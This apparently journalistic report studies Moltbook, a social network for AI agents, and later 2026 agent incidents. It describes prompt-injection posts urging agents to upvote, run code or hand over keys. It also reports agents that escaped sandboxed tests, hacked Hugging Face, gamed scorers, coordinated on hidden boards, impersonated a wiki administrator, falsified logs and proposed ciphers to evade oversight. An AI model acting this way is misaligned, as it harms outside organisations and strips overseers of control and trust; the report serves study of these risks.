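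This is the best evidence against the claim that conversation steadily pulled agents toward a shared cause. But averages can hide exceptions, such as Eudaemon_0 adopting another agent's distinction between sincerity and showing off. The tests also measured only what agents wrote about, so they would miss an agent that kept its usual subjects but started following someone else's instructions in its work.

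Findings differed between studies. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), which presents another dataset from the site, summarizes earlier research, including work by Feng and colleagues, as showing that agents drifted from their assigned roles and toward the kinds of posts that received upvotes. The studies may disagree because they measured different features of the posts or different groups of agents.

Agents also had little feedback to learn from. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9 percent of posts and 97.3 percent of comments received no upvotes. Until about 1 March, the checklist that agents fetched did not tell them to look for replies to their own posts, and an agent that never looks at the responses to its posts can't adapt to them, however good its model is. Most authors (91.4 percent) never commented in their own threads.

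### Conversation without much exchange

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first forty days. Only 3.3 percent of the links between accounts were mutual, meaning that accounts almost never responded to those that had responded to them. For comparison, the researchers cite 22 percent for Twitter and 30 to 60 percent for Reddit. The Twitter figure measures how often people follow each other, so it isn't directly comparable, but the gap with Reddit is large.

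Most threads were also shallow. In 85.6 percent of those with comments, no comment got a reply. A classifier found no argumentative connection between 64.6 percent of comments and the posts they answered, and found open disagreement in 0.01 percent of cases. The classifier was trained on human debates, so it may have missed some ways agents argue. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds. A language model can read and answer that quickly, but many comments shared almost no words with the post.

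The site's instructions seemed to affect agents more than other agents did. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after six changes to Moltbook's instruction files. After Moltbook added limits for new accounts to the files on 8 February, the average number of actions on an account's first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0. After it added an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while", daily posts fell by 48 percent. General encouragement to upvote had little visible effect. After upvoting became a step in the checklist, the share of comments with upvotes rose slightly, from 4.4 to 4.8 percent.

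Some of these effects may have had other causes, because there was no comparison group and other things changed at the same time. If Moltbook's server enforced the limits on new accounts, they would have applied whether or not the agents followed instructions. But the overall pattern fits how OpenClaw works, and it supports Simon Willison's worry about agents that fetch instructions from a website.

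### Similar curves from a different crowd

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) used a much longer record, which ran to 6 October and contained 4,189,979 posts, 19,617,496 comments and 184,909 active accounts. The study examined whether activity on Moltbook followed the same statistical patterns as activity on human social media.

Moltbook resembled human social networks in many respects. A few posts received enormous numbers of comments, while most received hardly any. Attention also faded at a similar rate, with a ten-hour-old post receiving new comments about one tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post. Bigger discussions grew wider rather than deeper, and in those with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically three levels deep.

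Moltbook differed most clearly from Reddit in its upvotes. A Reddit discussion with ten times as many comments as another has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it had only about six times as many (upvotes grew with the number of comments raised to the power 0.79). The researchers ruled out several explanations, including downvotes, the author's standing and the age of the post, but did not find the cause.

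The similarities don't show that agents were behaving like people in any deeper sense. If accounts commented at random on whatever was near the top of the feed, popular posts would stay visible and collect more comments, so a few would become huge without any account understanding them. De Marzo and colleagues attributed the patterns partly to agents following majorities and connecting to whatever was already popular. These patterns concern how comments were distributed, so they are compatible with the emptiness that Zerhoudi and colleagues described after examining whether comments answered anything.

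De Marzo and colleagues also warned that in a network with a few extremely well-connected accounts, false information could persist indefinitely and reach everyone. This prediction is based on the shape of the network and holds only if agents pass on what they read. The tests of agents' later posts found little sign that they did.

The longer record also shows that the boom was brief. Active accounts peaked at about 124,000 a week during the launch and later fell by more than 90 percent. By early October Moltbook still had about 10,000 new posts a day, but only a few dozen new accounts were becoming active. Bots had flooded 0.8 percent of posts with spam. Those posts held about half of all the comments collected, and the researchers excluded them.

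### Posts that told agents to do something

Manik and Wang found that about 18 percent of 39,026 posts contained language meant to get the reader to act, according to a summary by Zerhoudi and colleagues. Most such language is harmless, such as instructions for fixing a bug. The Simula Research Laboratory searched specifically for prompt injections and found them in 2.6 percent of the content it studied, according to Li.

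10a Labs did the most detailed work on malicious posts. It used a language model to sort 228,684 posts, published by about 39,500 accounts between 28 January and 13 February, and experts checked about 400 of the results. The model labeled 18.28 percent of the posts harmful, a category that included insults and manipulation. Explicitly malicious posts, which a security specialist also reviewed, made up 1.48 percent, or 3,378 posts. They included:

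- fake system messages that told agents to upvote or follow an account
- add-ons that downloaded untrusted instructions into an agent's skill folder
- requests for passwords and API keys
- commands that would run unknown code on the owner's computer
- offers of free access to Claude through a stranger's server, which could read everything the agent sent

The company sorted the malicious posts by similarity into 74 classes, though these don't represent 74 different ways to attack an agent. The largest class, with 6.13 percent of the malicious posts, was a trading scam posted by two accounts. The second largest, also from two accounts, was false predictions that civilization would collapse. Another class, links to cryptocurrency scams, involved 112 accounts.

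A few accounts posted much of the harmful material. Hackerclaw and thehackerman published 7,179 harmful posts in one day, about a sixth of the harmful posts in the sample. Besides the slogan, they posted 1,884 messages with hidden instructions to upvote and follow. In the larger dataset, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that ten of 30,528 authors had produced 20.5 percent of the toxic, manipulative or malicious material. Those ten received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes.

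Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 7.2 percent of items as malicious, nearly five times the share that 10a Labs found, although the two groups defined the category in almost the same words. Zerhoudi's group included comments and covered a longer period. Their automatic method compared each item with labeled examples, and no specialist checked the results. Some of the malicious items were inept, including at least fifteen posts that showed the same attack command failing with the same error.

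Counting malicious posts shows how often agents might have encountered an attack but not how often attacks worked, and 10a Labs did not try to measure whether agents obeyed the posts. An agent that visited often would have seen some dangerous instructions in ordinary discussions. This supports the security specialists' warnings, though the mass hijacking that some of them feared remained unproven.

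### What changes if people wrote the posts

Several researchers assumed that AI agents were posting without direct human involvement, which others disputed. Li and colleagues wrote that there were "no human users in the interaction loop". *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) says that "AI agents operate independently" and organize themselves without continuous human guidance. Zerhoudi and colleagues also called every participant an AI agent, though much of their paper shows how strongly human-written instructions shaped the results.

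De Marzo and colleagues were more careful and acknowledged that nobody could fully verify the agents' autonomy. They argued that there was too much activity for people to have directed each interaction. People could still have guided the agents through scripts or standing instructions.

The assumption matters most for the findings about influence. A script that advertises a coin every half hour won't respond to votes, and an agent whose owner has told it to write only about coffee probably won't either. If there were many such accounts, their failure to adapt is weak evidence of what language models would do if left to talk freely. That failure is still evidence against Ross Douthat's suggestion that Moltbook's agents could radicalize one another.

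Some examples clearly support the view that Moltbook was theater, especially the "No more humans" slogan and the flood of comments on 5 February. Neither looks like the work of agents with opinions. But Li's method can't show that the same is true of most of the site, and it didn't establish where the secret-language posts came from.

The security findings depend least on whether a person or an agent wrote the posts. 10a Labs said its conclusions would hold either way, since a command that steals a password works the same no matter who posts it. Authorship matters more for deciding how to respond. If a few people were behind most of the attacks, Moltbook could have removed much of the danger by blocking their accounts and limiting how fast anyone could post. If ordinary agents had started writing such posts on their own, their owners and the companies that trained the models would have had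 to act too.

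## Meta's purchase, later agent incidents and second judgments

On 3 February, Sam Altman suggested that Moltbook might be a fad but OpenClaw was not. Twelve days later, he announced that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, was joining OpenAI. Meta bought Moltbook just over three weeks after that, and neither OpenAI nor Meta gave the famous posts as a reason.

### What OpenAI and Meta wanted

Several large AI companies had been courting Steinberger for weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hires OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger in push toward autonomous agents* (2026). Reuters' *OpenClaw founder Steinberger joins OpenAI, open-source bot becomes foundation* (2026) quotes a post in which Altman wrote that Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents". OpenClaw moved to a foundation with OpenAI's support, and OpenAI did not take it over. The program would remain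 open source and keep working with other companies' models, according to Outlook Business' *Peter Steinberger*.

OpenAI therefore gained the developer and his ideas, but no exclusive right to the software. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger is joining OpenAI*, reported that Altman particularly liked Steinberger's ideas for getting agents to interact. Altman wrote that "the future is going to be extremely multi-agent", and he expected this to become central to OpenAI's products. He had little interest in the forum, but he shared the expectation that had drawn Karpathy and Clark to it, that large numbers of agents would soon deal with one another.

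Meta announced its purchase of Moltbook on 10 March without disclosing the price. Matt Schlicht and his business partner, Ben Parr, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division. In a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, a Meta spokesperson praised "their approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory" and expected the team to open up new ways for agents to work for people and businesses.

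A directory like this would let one person's agent find another's and check whom it represents. For example, an agent looking for a plumber could confirm that it had reached the plumber's own agent before sending a deposit. Schlicht had been planning an identity service since the first week, and Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* (2026) describes the whole site as a way for agents to verify who they are, connect and do tasks for their owners.

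Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) took the remark about the directory as a clue to Meta's interest, while Reuters' *Meta Buys AI Agent Networking Platform Moltbook* (2026) presented the deal as part of a race for talent and technology. Both explanations are plausible, but Moltbook's identity system was unreliable. Jamieson O'Reilly had used a trick to get an account in Grok's name, and the open database had exposed every agent's key. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also didn't need Moltbook's small audience.

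The posts probably mattered to the purchase indirectly, by making the site famous. But the purchase isn't evidence that agents wrote them, since a directory of agents would be just as useful if people had written every viral post. In its headline about the sale, TechCrunch said Moltbook had gone viral "because of fake posts". That view was common by March, though it rested on a few traced screenshots.

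### The site under Meta

Particle.news' *Meta Acquires Moltbook, the AI‑Agent Social Network, Bringing Founders to Superintelligence Labs*, citing an internal post seen by Axios, reports that existing users could stay on Moltbook, though there were signs this might be temporary. By October far fewer accounts were active than at its launch, but Moltbook was still running in early December.

The advertised number of agents kept growing because it included every account ever registered. On 6 June the site listed 2,895,874 agents and described 206,839 of them, about 7 percent, as "human-verified", up from about 1 percent in the first week. The label still meant only that a person had claimed the account.

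Meta also inherited the math puzzle that Moltbook introduced in February. Its garbled text and time limit make it much easier for a language model than for a person, but people could still pass it with a model's help. Meta does not appear to have announced a stricter test. In late July, a bot from another website, ChillSpace, was still copying its messages to Moltbook, although it was apparently not an agent.

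### Agents that broke out of tests

That summer, AI companies disclosed agent behavior far more serious than anything documented on Moltbook. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company reported the attack to the police. Days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, OpenAI said it had been testing the models' hacking skills and had made them less likely to refuse such work. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released.

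The models were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. It found that several Claude models had also left supposedly sealed environments and broken into three organizations, the first in April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. One model had tried to obtain money without permission.

OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Their report, published on 26 August, described about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Ingram (2026) wrote in *Yes, we should be very worried about the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI had not known the board existed. One message read "Woah! Covert mailbox among agents!"

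The agents involved had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the software that scored them. Some risked failing their own task to get information for what they called the "collective". Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that 1,300 transcripts were examined. An agent considered alerting a human in at most six of them, and none did so.

The investigators had found that the agents used more than one message board. Another came to light in early September, when outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki in the spring. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasized in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that these agents were doing ordinary web searches, so their behavior can't be explained by a hacking test that gave them the idea. According to Moody (2026) in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, some of them edited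 the wiki under a name made to look like its administrator's. This reversed the impersonation on Moltbook, where people had pretended to be agents.

Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had known about the wiki before the attack on Hugging Face and had kept it out of the outside investigation. The company later disclosed many more cases of misconduct by its agents. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June.

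### Why the evidence was better

People reading Moltbook could see the posts but not the instructions behind them. OpenAI knew what it had asked its agents to do and had transcripts of their reasoning and the commands they ran. Hugging Face also reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from logs. The investigators therefore didn't have to guess from a message's style whether a person had written it, and they could often see what an agent did after reading it.

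Scott Alexander had proposed in February that a post on Moltbook should count as real if it had real causes and real effects. Few Moltbook posts clearly met that standard, but many of the messages on OpenAI's hidden board did, because they concerned tasks the agents had been given and helped the agents break into another company.

The transcripts also let investigators correct an early mistake. At first most people, including Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Within about six weeks of the attack, the investigators found that most of the attackers were trying to learn how the scoring worked. By contrast, ten months after Karpathy shared the post calling for private spaces, it was still unclear how much of it the agent's owner had written.

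The evidence from OpenAI had serious gaps, however:

- Agents had tried to falsify the records of what they did. Most of these attempts failed, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.
- The investigators needed GPT-5.6 Sol to help them read the transcripts. It was one of the models that had carried out the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.
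- Most of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and nobody knows why, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.
- The investigation did not cover a later break-in, between 13 and 19 July, in which other agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI also had an interest in how the incident looked, and it decided what the investigators could examine. The omission of the wiki shows why that matters. Researchers studying Moltbook could download nearly everything posted there, even if they couldn't tell who was behind it. With OpenAI, outsiders could be much more confident that agents had acted without being told to, but they couldn't be confident that they had heard about every case.

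The wiki is the closest parallel to Moltbook, because outsiders again began with public text by unknown authors. One useful clue this time was that computers at OpenAI's internet addresses had visited the wiki just before the activity stopped. Moltbook's public data contained nothing comparable to tie a post to a particular model or an owner's prompt.

### Why these agents cooperated

Moltbook's agents mostly ignored one another, but the Hugging Face attack shows that at least the models OpenAI was testing by July could work together.

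Those models were newer and more capable, but they were also in a different situation. Many of OpenAI's agents faced the same obstacle, so whatever one learned about the scoring could help the rest. Each agent on Moltbook had its own owner and work, and it usually gained nothing by answering a stranger's post about consciousness. Kahn had pointed out in February that nothing on the site rewarded agents for developing a private code. Moltbook's agents may have failed to cooperate more because they had no shared task than because they lacked ability.

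This also limits what the attack shows about the January posts. The attack makes it more plausible that agents would set up a hidden channel when they had a use for one, but it doesn't make it more likely that a particular agent on Moltbook had such a use, especially when the agent's owner was selling a messaging app.

Unlike in February, the arguments after the attack were about how to describe what the agents had done, not whether people had secretly written the messages. Alexander acknowledged that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and that a hacking test invites hacking, but he still considered the attack a clear case of a misaligned AI. Glyn Moody disliked the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person. Gary Marcus and other critics made a similar complaint about an essay in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the groups of agents as secret civilizations.

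### Who looked back at Moltbook

Few experts seem to have reconsidered Moltbook publicly after these incidents. The journalist Mathew Ingram made the clearest comparison on 3 September. He said OpenAI's message board reminded him of Moltbook, "but with real agents engaged in subterfuge", and called Moltbook "a kind of pseudo-AI social-media sideshow".

Ingram was very worried by the attack, but he did not claim that the people frightened by Moltbook had been right. If anything, he used the site as an example of something that had looked similar and turned out not to matter. His contrast is a little too sharp, because many of Moltbook's accounts did belong to real agents, though there was no good evidence that those agents had deceived anyone on their own initiative.

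He also thought that what OpenAI's agents had done made the question of whether they were conscious "seem a little moot". (Alex Tabarrok had argued much the same about Moltbook in January.)

Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, listed his earlier article about Moltbook as related reading at the top of his roughly 11,000-word review of the attack. This suggests he saw some connection, but it doesn't show who he thought had been right.

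Several writers who had covered Moltbook closely did not bring it up. Alexander's essay on the attack doesn't mention it, and neither does Platformer's column on the investigation. The Center for AI Safety had called the results on Moltbook a harbinger in February, but its newsletter about the escapes did not claim that the warning had come true. These writers may have thought Moltbook was unrelated to the later incidents, or they may have had no need for doubtful screenshots once they had transcripts, so the omissions don't mean they retracted what they wrote in February.

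In February, Jack Clark asked how agents might use Moltbook to coordinate on a large scale. In August, in *Import AI 471*, he treated the Hugging Face attack as a wake-up call mainly because the agents had cooperated (Clark, 2026). His earlier question was a good one, though the agents in the attack had built their own channels and did not need a public forum.

In October, Stine Lyngsø Beltoft and colleagues published an analysis of more than 500 Moltbook posts that proposed new languages, some to save on computing costs and others to evade human oversight. An AI persona called Wib&Wob had introduced a prominent example, Symbiotica, a cipher made of symbols with data hidden in them. A cipher with working parts is more substantial than a call for secrecy in plain English, but to show that agents were coordinating, researchers would need to find other agents using it. Even then, they would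 need to know whether Wib&Wob's owner had asked for it.
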